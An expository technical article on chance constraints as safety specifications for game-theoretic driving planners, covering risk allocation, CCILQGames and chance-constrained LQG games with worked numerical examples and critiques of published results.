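# Chance constraints as safety specifications for learned controllers

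## What a limit on collision probability says

A chance constraint requires that the probability of a stated unsafe event, such as a collision, be at most a chosen value. Engineers use chance constraints for cars, aircraft, spacecraft and mobile robots because noise usually makes it impossible to guarantee that the event will never happen. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a small passenger aircraft whose shortest route skirts a storm. A route along the edge of the storm leaves no room for a gust. Moving the route outward lowers the risk and lengthens the flight, but a strong enough gust could typically still push the aircraft into the storm. The passengers have to accept a little risk, but they can require that it stay below a limit they choose, in this case 0.001%.

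A *policy* is a rule that maps what a controller observes to what it does, for example from position estimates to amounts of braking and steering. An engineer can derive a policy from equations, and the result may be a single matrix multiplication. A *learned policy* is one that a training procedure fits to data, such as recordings of human drivers, or finds by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Today it is usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of the positions, speeds and actions of everyone involved in a run, from beginning to end. Two runs of the same policy from the same starting point give different trajectories because wind, tyre grip, sensor error and other people's behaviour vary.

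Talk of the probability of a collision therefore presupposes a probability law for all those disturbances. That law is the *model*. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, set this out formally: a starting state, a policy and a law for how the state changes together fix one probability distribution over trajectories. With π for the policy and M for the model (starting state included), the chance constraint is

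P(unsafe event under policy π and model M) ≤ ε

The constraint has four parts, and changing any of them changes what the constraint guarantees. The event is what counts as unsafe, such as two cars coming closer than 3 m. The horizon is the period over which the event counts, so a probability for the next ten seconds doesn't apply to a year of driving. The probability law is M. The limit, ε, is the largest probability of the event that the designer will tolerate. Many papers instead state the probability of staying safe, so their 0.95 is an ε of 0.05 here.

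The collision probability on the left-hand side depends on both the policy π and M, so it is undefined for a policy alone.

On a road, much of M is other drivers, who react to what a car does. If one car noses into a gap, the car behind may brake or close up. A *dynamic game* describes this situation mathematically. Several agents act over time, each with its own objectives, such as reducing delay, fuel use and discomfort, and each agent's actions change what the others face. To predict how the agents will behave, planners usually look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, as *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) explains, no vehicle can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Under a shared rule such as "stay 3 m apart", whether one driver's move breaks the rule also depends on where the other driver goes. A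 set of policies is a *generalized Nash equilibrium* if it meets the shared constraints and no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still meeting them. *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (Zhong, Shimizu and Chen, 2022) and *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (Ren, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2025) present driving planners that seek such an equilibrium with chance constraints as the rules. For any one car in such a game, M includes the policies of all the others.

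### From a probability to a distance

Suppose a planner predicts the gap to another car at one moment in the near future, and the prediction is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. The gap must be at least 3 m with probability at least 0.95, the distance and threshold that Zhong and colleagues use. How large must the mean predicted gap be?

A Gaussian quantity falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. So the mean gap has to be at least 3 + 1.645 × 1 = 4.645 m. The extra 1.645 m is the *safety margin*. In general,

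mean gap ≥ required gap + z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation and z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a probability of exactly ε in the lower tail.

This calculation makes chance constraints usable because it replaces the condition on the random gap with an ordinary inequality on the predicted mean, which an optimiser can treat like a speed limit. Charnes and Cooper (1963) were already converting problems with random data into deterministic ones in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*.

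Real gaps between cars are two-dimensional, and the region outside a circle around the other car is awkward for an optimiser to handle. Ren and colleagues draw a straight line that touches the circle and require the relative position to stay on the far side of it. Every position beyond the line is also outside the circle, and the straight boundary lets the planner use the one-dimensional formula. However, the planner also forbids some safe positions.

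The designer chooses only ε in this calculation. The standard deviation and the bell shape come from M. If the true standard deviation were 2 m, a car holding to 4.645 m would break the 3 m rule about 21% of the time.

### One moment or the whole manoeuvre

In Zhong and colleagues' lane-merging test, the planner looks 3 seconds ahead in 20 steps, and a *per-step constraint* requires a 95% probability of safety at each step separately. A *joint constraint* limits the probability of any violation over the whole horizon, which is probably what a passenger would take "95% safe" to mean.

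Meeting a safety constraint with 95% probability at each of twenty steps does not guarantee that the whole merge is 95% safe. By the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Twenty risks of 5% add up to 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing about the merge. The per-step constraint is compatible with a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of a merge without violations if violations at different steps are independent, and with a 95% chance if they all occur in the same runs.

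In simulations by Zhong and colleagues, all the constraints held in 48% of 100 merging runs, and in 51% of runs at an intersection and at a roundabout. The per-step form explains only part of this. The most-violated single constraint failed in 16 to 18 runs out of 100, where the limit allows about five, and the planner's linear approximations carry no strict guarantee even for one constraint at one step. Still, someone who took "threshold 0.95" to apply to the whole manoeuvre would have greatly overestimated how often all the constraints held.

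To limit the joint risk, the planner divides ε among the steps and constraints, a procedure known as *risk allocation*. By the union bound, if the separate risks add up to no more than ε, the joint risk is also no more than ε, however the violations overlap. With 20 steps and a joint ε of 0.05, an equal split gives each step 0.0025. The matching z is 2.807, so the mean gap must be 5.807 m instead of 4.645 m. Ren and colleagues divide the same 0.05 equally over 50 steps and over every constraint at each step. In the running example, which has a single constraint, 50 steps would require 6.09 m. Even a thousand steps would require only 6.89 m, because the tail of a Gaussian thins out so fast that the required gap grows slowly with the number of steps.

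An equal split is rarely the best one. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who may hit the wall with probability at most 0.1% over the race. Driving close to the wall gains nothing on a straight but shortens the path at the corner, so a sensible driver keeps away from the wall on the straights and uses the allowed risk at the corner. Similarly, in the merge, if the one step where closeness helps most gets half of the 0.05 and the other nineteen share the rest, the required gap at that step falls from 5.81 m to 4.96 m, while the gap at each of the others rises by about 20 cm.

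Ono and colleagues work out how much more cautious than necessary the division makes the controller. If no two violations can occur in the same run, it adds no excess caution. If violations are independent, it adds very little: with a limit of 1%, the true risk is about 0.99%. If all N constraints fail together or not at all, the true risk is only ε/N, which for the merge is 0.25% when the designer accepted 5%. They expect practical problems to be closer to the first two cases, since hitting an obstacle at one step does not usually imply hitting it at another. That is hard to accept for closely spaced steps like those in the merge, which are 0.15 seconds apart. A car that is too close at one step will very likely be too close at the next. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) attributes the excess caution to this neglected correlation and notes that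 the excess grows with the number of time steps. Engineers still use the method because it is simple and errs on the safe side, and *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) relies on the same inequality.

Schmid and colleagues avoid the waste by treating the joint constraint exactly. They add one bit to the state to record whether the trajectory has been safe so far, then compute the lowest-cost policy that meets the limit. Their solution shows two odd features of joint constraints. Once the bit has flipped to "unsafe", later caution can't undo the violation, so the policy minimises cost alone. A car whose gap has fallen below 3 m once is therefore no longer constrained to keep its distance. The lowest-cost policy may also involve a random choice. Given one policy that is safe with probability 99% and a lower-cost one at 90%, a controller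 can meet a 95% requirement by choosing between them at random before departure, with a 5/9 chance of taking the safer one. The average meets the requirement, but passengers on trips that use the other policy face a 10% risk. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications.

Joint constraints also need a finite time horizon because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Controllers meant to run indefinitely therefore tend to use per-step limits.

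### Limits on average cost and on the worst case

Many planning and learning methods limit an expected cost instead. Suppose the cost is the depth, in metres, by which a car intrudes into the 3 m zone, and its average is limited to 5 cm per trip. A policy that intrudes by 10 cm on every second trip meets that limit. So does a policy that drives into the other car, a 3 m intrusion, on one trip in sixty. Both policies have the same expected cost, but their probabilities of a violation are 50% and 1.7%. Ono and colleagues object to expected-cost limits because they do not in general bound the probability of failure, and neither does attaching a large penalty to failure.

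But in the same example, a chance constraint with ε = 0.05 on "gap below 3 m" rejects the policy that comes 10 cm too close and accepts the one that crashes. The constraint reflects severity only through the choice of event, so a designer who cares about crashes needs a separate constraint on crashes, with a much smaller ε. The two kinds of limit coincide when the cost is 1 for a trip with any violation and 0 for a clean trip, because the expected cost is then the joint probability. Schmid and colleagues' extra bit is a way to compute that probability.

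A worst-case guarantee requires the rule to hold for every disturbance in a specified set, regardless of how likely each one is. If the gap prediction could never be off by more than 4 m, a mean gap of 7 m would be enough. The running example models the error as Gaussian, which has no largest value, so no finite mean gap would satisfy the guarantee.

Chance constraints began as an alternative to worst-case planning. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, recall that the idea came out of work for Standard Oil of New Jersey on making, storing and distributing heating oil, for which demand depends on the weather. The planners first modelled the problem as a game against nature, in which nature picks the worst possible weather. They found this "clairvoyant malevolence" a poor description of weather. The company's policy was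 to meet all demand, but it lacked the resources to do so in some cold spells and had fallen short several times. The planners wanted to write down a policy that holds almost always. They replaced the opponent with a probability distribution and the absolute rule with a limit on the probability of breaking it, and Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*.

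Researchers soon brought opponents back in chance-constrained games, which they have studied since the 1960s. *Nonlinear Complementarity Problems for n-Player Strategic Chance-constrained Games* (Zhang, Hadji and colleagues, 2022) analyses a version in which each player maximises the payoff it can count on with, say, 90% confidence. The driving games of Zhong and colleagues and Ren and colleagues apply the probability to the cars' positions instead, to limit how often cars come too close.

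### Computed policies and trained ones

In the planning literature, the policy and the proof are derived from the same model. Ren and colleagues start from matrices that describe how the cars move and how large the noise is. They use these to compute both a feedback rule and the safety margins, and prove that an equilibrium of the resulting game satisfies the chance constraints under that same model.

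Many controllers are now learned. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview with the designer of a set of robot tasks, describes the usual method, in which a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings, after which the robot can do the task. For driving, Lin and Tian describe networks that imitate experts or learn by trial and error in simulation, and they note that it is hard to see why such a network acts as it does. Even general-purpose language models can serve as controllers. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid.

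The inequality still makes sense for a network, because a collision has a definite probability when the network runs in a chosen model M. But imitating demonstrations does not by itself keep that probability below ε, and no short formula gives its value. This leaves open which parts of the guarantee still hold when the policy is a trained network, and what can replace the proof.

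## How game-theoretic planners enforce the limit

Zhong and colleagues note that computing even an ordinary Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. Their planner and the one by Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the driving problem with a game that a computer can solve exactly and writing the probability limits into the drivers' costs.

The replacement is a *linear-quadratic game*. The state lists the positions, headings and speeds of all the cars. The next state is a matrix times the current one, plus matrices times everyone's controls, plus noise. Each driver's cost is a sum of squares, such as squared distance from the lane centre and squared acceleration. A computer solves this game backwards in time. At the last step, each driver's best control is a linear function of the state and of the other drivers' controls, so the equilibrium is the solution of a set of simultaneous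 linear equations. That solution gives the cost of reaching any state at the last step, which is again quadratic, and the same calculation then works for the step before. Each driver ends up with a rule for every step:

action = −K × state − α

The matrix K sets how strongly the driver reacts to the state, and α is an adjustment fixed in advance for that moment.

This kind of game can't include a limit on probability directly, because the limit isn't a sum of squares. Both planners therefore penalize the drivers for breaking the limit and adjust the penalty until the limit holds.

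### CCILQGames

*Stochastic Dynamic Games in Belief Space* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier planner that penalizes constraint violations with a fixed weight. The planner searches for an equilibrium among drivers who act on *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the true state, given the noisy measurements and the controls so far. Zhong and colleagues describe the penalty as exponential, with a weight that an engineer sets by hand. No weight corresponds to a stated probability such as 95%. If the weight is too small the cars collide, and if it is too large they barely move, so the engineer has to find a usable value by trial and error.

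Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, CCILQGames (for "chance-constrained iterative linear-quadratic games"), adjusts the weights automatically. It starts from a rough guess at everyone's controls and simulates them without noise, which gives a *nominal trajectory*. A car's equations of motion are nonlinear, since how far it moves north, for instance, depends on the cosine of its heading. The planner therefore *linearizes* them, replacing each curve by its tangent at the nominal trajectory. The approximation is accurate near that trajectory and worsens farther from it.

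The planner then uses a Kalman filter to work out how uncertain the drivers will be at each step. The filter keeps a best estimate of the state and a covariance matrix, which describes the spread of the estimate's error. Predicting the next state widens the spread, and taking a new measurement narrows it. In the linearized model, neither change depends on the sensor readings, so the planner can compute all the spreads before the manoeuvre begins.

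Once the planner has a spread for every step, it can turn each constraint into a safety margin. To do this, it linearizes the constraint as well and uses the Gaussian formula to set the margin at z standard deviations, where z depends on the chosen ε. For example, "at least 3 m apart at step 12 with probability 95%" becomes an inequality on the mean state at step 12.

The charge for each constraint has two parts:

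λ × shortfall + (μ/2) × shortfall²

The shortfall is the amount by which the constraint misses its target. The squared term alone would always leave a small violation, because the first centimetre of intrusion costs almost nothing. The multiplier λ puts a price on that first centimetre. After each round the planner updates both numbers:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ × shortfall), μ ← φμ, with φ greater than 1

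The planner raises λ for any constraint that is still violated and lowers it, but never below zero, for any constraint satisfied with slack. This scheme is the *augmented Lagrangian method*, a standard way to solve constrained problems as a series of unconstrained ones.

In each round, the planner approximates the drivers' costs, including the constraint penalties, by quadratics. It solves the resulting linear-quadratic game and moves the nominal trajectory part of the way towards the solution. It then linearizes again around the new trajectory and repeats these steps until the plan converges. After that, it updates λ and μ and begins another round, stopping when the largest remaining constraint error falls below a tolerance. On a laptop, the full calculation took about 0.1 seconds for a two-car merge and 0.4 seconds for a three-car roundabout.

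The game is this easy to solve only under the strong assumption that all the drivers receive the same measurement, with the same error, and know all the controls the others have applied. They therefore hold the same belief. Zhong and colleagues prove that applying the noise-free game's equilibrium rule to the Kalman filter's estimate then gives an equilibrium of the noisy linear-quadratic game. Drivers with separate sensors would hold different beliefs, and each would have to reason about what the others had seen.

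The planner also drops a term that describes how the penalty depends on the spread, because computing its derivatives would be slow. It looks only for a local equilibrium, in which no driver can gain by slightly changing its policy.

### How often the limits held

Zhong and colleagues ran CCILQGames 100 times in each of three scenarios, a merge, a three-car intersection and a roundabout, requiring each constraint to hold with at least 95% probability at each step. They drew the noise from the same distributions that the planner assumed. For comparison, they also ran a planner with its penalty weight fixed at either 1 or 400. The figures are numbers of runs out of 100.

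| Scenario | Result | CCILQGames | Fixed weight 1 | Fixed weight 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Most-violated constraint failed | 18 | 54 | 33 |
| Merge | All constraints held | 48 | 13 | 35 |
| Intersection | Most-violated constraint failed | 16 | 62 | 25 |
| Intersection | All constraints held | 51 | 6 | 65 |
| Roundabout | Most-violated constraint failed | 18 | 54 | 22 |
| Roundabout | All constraints held | 51 | 19 | 32 |

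CCILQGames beat the fixed penalties everywhere except at the intersection, where it kept all constraints in 51 runs, compared with 65 for the heavy penalty. In the heavily penalised plan, however, only one of the three cars crosses, and the other two turn back. Which planner looks safer at the intersection also depends on whether violations are counted per step or jointly. CCILQGames had fewer failures on its most-violated constraint, 16 against 25, but it violated at least one constraint in more runs, 49 against 35.

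The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. Schwarting and colleagues' code was not public, so Zhong and colleagues wrote their own version, with quadratic and linear penalties in place of exponential ones. They also report only two weights, 1 and 400, and a value between them might have done better than either.

More seriously, CCILQGames missed its own target. The intersection scenario has 48 distance constraints, one for each of three pairs of cars at each of 16 steps. If each had a true risk of 5%, the chance that any one of them would fail in 16 or more of 100 runs is below 0.2%. Bad luck is therefore an implausible explanation, and so is a wrong noise model, because the test used the planner's own.

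The planner's linear approximations are the obvious possible causes, except for the linearized distance rule. Like the tangent line that Ren and colleagues draw, that rule forbids some safe positions but allows no unsafe ones, so it can't be the cause.

Linearizing the motion is a better candidate. Suppose a car's heading is off by 20° from a planned straight path. Over 10 m of travel, it advances 9.4 m along the path, while the linear model predicts 10 m. This 60 cm error is comparable to a safety margin, and the planner's spreads don't include it.

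A second cause is probably that the margin covers only part of the variation in the true gap. CCILQGames sets the margin from the Kalman filter's spread, which is the uncertainty about where the cars are, given the measurements. During a run, noise also pushes the cars away from the plan, and the drivers' rules bring them back only gradually. A rough calculation for a single position coordinate shows how large the effect could be. The test uses variances of 0.1 for the noise added at each step and 0.6 for each measurement. With these values, the filter's error variance settles at 0.2, and the estimate itself moves at random with a variance of 0.1 per step. If the drivers' corrections leave only four steps' worth of that movement in place, a margin meant for a 5% risk gives a 17% risk.

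One of the two remedies Zhong and colleagues suggest is *model predictive control*, in which the planner computes a plan, carries out its first moments and then plans again from the latest measurements. This should help with both causes, since each new plan starts from where the cars now seem to be. They did not test it in their own three scenarios, but they cite a drone planner by Zhu and Alonso-Mora (2019) that combined the same linearization with replanning and had no violations in its experiments. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to overtaking. It models the other driver's acceleration as Gaussian, with a mean and variance from real driving data, converts the chance constraint with the same formula, and keeps re-optimising the car's speed as it passes. With replanning, though, each new plan is allowed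 the full ε again, so ε no longer limits the risk of the whole manoeuvre.

The other suggestion is the Bonferroni correction, which amounts to an equal risk allocation. It addresses the gap between per-step and joint limits but doesn't correct an underestimated spread. If the 18% in the merge came entirely from such an underestimate, the true standard deviation would be 1.8 times the assumed one. Dividing a 5% limit over 20 steps would then reduce that constraint's risk only to about 6%, instead of the intended 0.25%.

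### The chance-constrained LQG game

Ren and colleagues wanted a planner with a proof, and they criticise CCILQGames for guaranteeing neither that the algorithm converges nor that the result is safe. Their game is linear-quadratic from the outset, with Gaussian noise (hence "LQG"), and the drivers observe the state exactly. Nonlinear car dynamics must still be linearized around a reference path before the planner can start, and the proof does not cover this step.

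Once the planner has divided the joint ε equally, it replaces each collision circle, of radius R, with the half-plane beyond a tangent (in more dimensions, a half-space). It draws the tangent at a reference point on the circle, which it picks for each pair of cars at each step. If n is the direction from the other car to that point, the constraint is

n · (mean relative position) ≥ R + z × σₙ

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the relative position along n. The choice of reference point also settles which car goes first. If the tangent lies across the lane ahead of the other car, the plan must put this car in front, even if dropping behind would cost less.

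In the version that Ren and colleagues posted in March 2025, the planner computes the spread as if nobody corrected for disturbances along the way. This fixes all the numbers on the right-hand side before the game starts, which keeps the problem simple. Drivers who steer back towards their plan should normally have a smaller spread than this, in which case the shortcut only adds caution. The likely error in CCILQGames is in the opposite direction. But the margins imply the stated probabilities only if the feedback rules never increase the spread along n.

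What remains is a linear-quadratic game with linear constraints on the mean path, and the planner solves it by *dual ascent*. Each constraint gets a price λ, the same for every driver. In each round the planner

1. solves the linear-quadratic game with the current prices added to the costs,
2. simulates the resulting mean path without noise, and
3. raises the price of every constraint that the path breaks and lowers the price of those with room to spare, never below zero.

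After the last round, the planner averages the prices from all rounds and solves the game once more with the averages.

In the running example, the mean gap must be 4.645 m. Suppose the drivers would settle on 4 m if violations carried no penalty, and each unit of penalty widens the gap by half a metre. The right penalty is then 1.29. In the first round, the gap is 64.5 cm too short, so a step size of 1 raises the penalty to 0.645. In the second, the gap is 32 cm too short and the penalty rises to 0.97. Each further round halves the remaining shortfall, so the gap approaches 4.645 m from below without reaching it. Averaging the penalties over all rounds slows convergence because the early ones were too low. After ten rounds, the averaged penalty leaves the gap 13 cm short, and the risk is 6.5% against a limit of 5%. After a hundred rounds, the gap is 1.3 cm short and the risk is 5.1%.

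The prices change only α in the drivers' rules. K, which determines how a driver responds to disturbances, depends only on the costs and the equations of motion. So the planner makes the cars safer by moving their planned paths apart, not by making them react more sharply when they are close together. In the driving test, each car's cost covers only its own distance from its goal and its own use of the controls. According to the published equations, a car therefore responds only to its own departures from the plan. It doesn't respond if a gust pushes another car towards it.

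### What the proof covers

Ren and colleagues prove that the prices approach values at which the drivers' policies form a generalized Nash equilibrium. In the March version the theorem bounds the distance still to go after k rounds:

D(λ\*) − D(average price) ≤ ξ/k

The *dual function* D is the lowest total of cost and charges that a driver can reach at given prices, and λ\* denotes the right prices. Running ten times as many rounds reduces the bound to a tenth. The constant ξ depends on how far the starting prices were from λ\*, which the planner doesn't know in advance.

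The abstract of the July 2025 revision describes the end point more precisely as a *feedback* generalized Nash equilibrium, in which each driver follows a rule that responds to the state as it develops. In an *open-loop* equilibrium, each driver instead commits at the start to a fixed list of controls.

Either way, it is an equilibrium of the reformulated game, which replaces the circles with tangents. A driver might still gain from a move that the original 3 m rule allows but the tangent forbids. This doesn't reduce safety, because the tangent is the stricter rule.

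The theorem assumes linear motion and Gaussian noise, and Ren and colleagues warn that the safety guarantee may fail otherwise, for example when the model doesn't match the real system. The theorem also assumes a *zero duality gap*: whatever the other drivers' policies, penalizing constraint violations with the right weights must give a driver the same lowest cost as imposing the constraints outright. This would hold if each driver could always find a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare, no matter what the others do. Ren and colleagues concede that this condition looks too strong for their setting. The drivers share the constraints, so if two of three cars are going to hit each other, the third has no policy that satisfies them all. Nobody has shown that the duality gap is zero for the driving games in question, and Ren and colleagues leave finding a weaker condition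 to future work.

The guarantee also applies only in the limit. Ren and colleagues say that they can guarantee neither the equilibrium nor the chance constraints after finitely many rounds, and every real computation stops after finitely many rounds. A planner can partly address this for safety by checking the constraints once it stops, because they are explicit inequalities on the mean path. A path that passes is as safe as the margins make it, whether or not the policies are an equilibrium.

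### Five seconds or ten

In the simulated test, three cars reach an intersection at the same time. The planner plans 10 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds, with ε = 0.05. Ren and colleagues compared it with a single-agent planner, which controls only the car coming from the top and treats the other two as moving obstacles. The single-agent planner samples 2,000 trajectories for the other cars, fits Gaussians to them and replans at each step under chance constraints.

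In 100 simulated runs, the game planner had collisions in 2% and the single-agent planner had none. It took 4.8 seconds on average until all the cars reached their goals with the game planner, and 9.6 seconds with the single-agent planner. With the game planner, the car from the top crosses first while the other two make room, whereas the single-agent planner makes it wait until both have passed.

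Some of that advantage arises because the game planner controls all three cars, so the other two make room. In the baseline, those two keep to their planned paths whatever the third car does, so it is sensible for the third to wait. The 4.8 seconds measure the benefit of cooperation when the planner can rely on it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method is in effect a central planner, which has every car's costs and dynamics and can't handle missing information or failed communication. The result doesn't show whether human drivers would cooperate in this way.

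The 2% collision rate is below the 5% limit, as the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence that the planner meets the limit. The 2% counts only collisions, but the limit also covers lane-keeping and speed. A planner with a true collision risk of 5% would have two or fewer collisions in 100 runs about 12% of the time. The simulation also used the same linear equations and Gaussian noise as the planner, so linearization error, a suspected cause of the trouble in CCILQGames, could not occur.

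It could occur in the second test, which used small wheeled robots in an area of 7 m by 3.5 m. A motion-capture system measured their positions, and the robots followed rules that the planner had computed beforehand from linearized equations. No robots collided in 50 runs with random goals, one of which was a crowded encounter of four robots. This result is encouraging for the linearization, at least at the speeds of toy-sized robots and with nearly perfect sensing.

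Slow computation limits both planners on the road. The game planner needed 3.6 seconds to work out its rules but almost no time to apply them, so a car approaching a junction would have to know several seconds ahead where everyone will start. The single-agent planner took 1.33 seconds per plan on the same laptop, although it was supposed to replan every 0.2 seconds.

### Samples in place of the Gaussian formula

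Both planners calculate their margins from the bell curve. The planner in *Scenario-Game ADMM* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) instead draws *scenarios*, each a possible outcome of everything uncertain, and requires the plan to satisfy the constraints in all of them. It averages the drivers' costs over the scenarios. The method works with any probability distribution, even an unknown one, as long as the planner can draw independent samples from it.

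In the running example, suppose the planner records 90 errors in the predicted gap and picks the smallest mean gap that would have kept 3 m in all 90 cases. That gap has a true risk above 5% only if none of the 90 errors fell among the worst 5% of possible errors, which has probability 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. The guarantee now contains two probabilities. The risk limit ε is 5% and applies to the drive. The *confidence error* δ is 1% and is the probability that the sample was misleading and the claim about ε is false. If the errors happen to be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, the sampled gap averages about 5.5 m, some 80 cm more than the formula gives, because the sampling method doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution.

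A real plan contains many choices instead of one, and the more freedom the planner has to fit its plan to the sampled scenarios, the more scenarios it needs. Li and colleagues find that high accuracy usually takes a large number of samples, each with its own copy of every constraint. To make the problem manageable, their planner solves a small game for each scenario in parallel, then brings the solutions together into a common plan by penalizing differences between them. This technique is the *alternating direction method of multipliers*, the "ADMM" in the paper's title. They prove that it converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium of the sampled game, and in their experiments it converged faster than a recent competing method.

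The approach in *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints* (2025) falls between the formula-based and sample-based ones. The motion is again linear and the distribution of the disturbances is unknown, but that distribution must belong to a class with a *concentration* property, which roughly means that large departures from typical values are very unlikely. This assumption is enough to reduce the problem to finding a more standard kind of equilibrium.

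Sampling removes the assumption about the shape of the noise, but Li and colleagues require the constraints to be *convex*, meaning that any plan halfway between two allowed plans is also allowed. Staying within a lane meets this requirement, but keeping 3 m from another car does not, because passing in front and passing behind may both be safe while the plan halfway between them hits the other car. A driving planner built on sampled scenarios would therefore still have to replace the 3 m circle with something like Ren and colleagues' half-space and decide beforehand which car goes first.

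## What the game assumes about other drivers

The planner by Ren and colleagues computes rules for all three cars at the intersection. In ordinary traffic it would control only one of them, and its rules for the other two would be predictions about people. The chance constraint then holds on the road only if those predictions are right, which takes four assumptions:

- The planner knows every driver's costs and how every car responds to its controls.
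- All the drivers have the same information, as CCILQGames also requires.
- Every driver minimises their own cost without error and expects the others to do the same.
- If the game has several equilibria, all the drivers play the same one.

Because Ren and colleagues assume full knowledge of the other drivers' costs and dynamics, they call their method "a central planner". They also give every driver the same penalty for breaking a shared constraint, so the model excludes a driver who cares less than the others about the 3 m rule and leaves them to keep the distance. Zhong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their equilibrium is the only one. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties*, warn that the results could be catastrophic if drivers depart from the single equilibrium that a planner has computed.

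The risk limit ε doesn't include the chance that one of these assumptions is false. The planners compute the gap's standard deviation from random disturbances and sensor noise, so the safety margin allows for a gust or a bad reading, but not for a driver who decides not to brake, because that decision changes the mean gap.

### The frozen robot problem

A planner that assumes other drivers won't cooperate can leave a car stuck. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, now often called the *frozen robot problem*. In a complex enough crowd, a robot that treats people as moving obstacles finds every path forward unsafe, so it stops or makes needless detours.

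This happens because the safety margins grow as the planner looks further ahead. Suppose a car is trying to merge between two others, and merging in the middle would leave 6 m to each. Its planner predicts that both neighbours will hold their speed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, so the standard deviation of their predicted positions grows by 0.5 m per second. Splitting a 5% limit between the two neighbours gives a z of 1.96. Three seconds ahead, the planner needs a fixed 3 m plus 1.96 × 1.5 m, or 5.94 m, on each side, and the merge just fits. Four seconds ahead, it needs 6.92 m, and no position satisfies both constraints. The car waits for a longer gap, which may never come in heavy traffic.

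Better prediction would help here, but it wouldn't make every merge possible. In denser traffic, a car that keeps its distance from the one in front might end up 2.5 m from the one behind. That breaks the 3 m rule even with perfect prediction, so the car can't merge unless the driver behind makes room.

People often make room, and Trautman and Krause argue that a robot should anticipate this. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues extended their prediction model to include cooperative collision avoidance and tested in 488 robot runs through dense crowds whether cooperation improves navigation. In his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman concludes that modeling cooperation is critical for both safety and efficiency.

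A game planner predicts this cooperation from the other drivers' cost functions. In the 2.5 m case, it predicts that the driver behind will brake, because that driver also has to satisfy the distance rule. With the 1 m standard deviation and 5% limit of the running example, the mean gap behind has to grow to 4.645 m, so the merge depends on that driver providing the extra 2.145 m. If that driver holds their speed, the mean gap stays at 2.5 m and the probability of breaking the 3 m rule is 69%.

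The same assumption makes the merge possible and exposes the car to error. It also explains much of the time Ren and colleagues' game planner saved at the intersection. A car following their rules wouldn't brake for a driver who failed to yield. A planner that recomputes its plan every fraction of a second could notice and back out, if there was still room.

### Two equilibria for one merge

In a merging example by Lin and Tian, vehicle A gets a higher payoff from yielding than from accelerating, whatever vehicle B does. If A's payoffs are as stated, B can count on A to yield. But Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic.

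Suppose instead that two identical cars, A and B, are side by side in lanes that join in three seconds, and each driver wants to change speed as little as possible. With the same standard deviation and risk limit as before, one car has to end up 4.645 m ahead on average. In the first equilibrium, A speeds up and ends up 2.32 m ahead of where it would have been, while B slows down and ends up 2.32 m behind. Neither driver can do better alone, because a smaller change would break the constraint and a larger one would take more effort. In the second equilibrium, the roles are reversed.

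Now suppose A's planner finds the equilibrium in which A goes first, and B's planner finds the one in which B does. Both cars gain 2.32 m and are still side by side at the merge. The probability that they are less than 3 m apart is 99.7%, and since the lanes have joined, they collide unless someone reacts in time. Yet each planner correctly calculated a 5% risk for the equilibrium it found. The same thing happens if each planner finds the equilibrium in which its own car yields, because both cars then drop back by 2.32 m and remain side by side.

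Besides the order, the drivers must agree on how to divide the 4.645 m between them. If A goes first, any split is a generalized Nash equilibrium, because each driver has to supply whatever the other doesn't. Using the same Lagrange multiplier for both drivers, as Ren and colleagues do, selects the equal split. If A plans for that split but B drops back by only 1 m, expecting A to do the rest, the mean gap is 3.32 m and the risk is 37%.

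The chance of a mismatch limits how low the true risk can go. Suppose the other driver follows the expected equilibrium 95% of the time and the opposite one 5% of the time. The total risk is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 99.7%, or about 10%, twice the 5% limit. Tightening ε reduces only the first term, so no safety margin around the expected equilibrium can bring the total below about 5%. Drivers who watch each other will often correct a mismatch before it becomes dangerous, but if both correct in the same direction, their cars stay side by side.

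More complicated merges have more equilibria. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that crosses a second car's lane to merge in front of or behind a third. The planner finds four distinct outcomes, from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one, depending on the weight on the merging car's delay and the penalty for closeness. It searches over joint trajectories, checks whether any one car could do better by changing only its own path, and returns the equilibrium with the lowest value of a global objective. Under mild conditions there is only one such equilibrium, so robots that share the objective will all find it.

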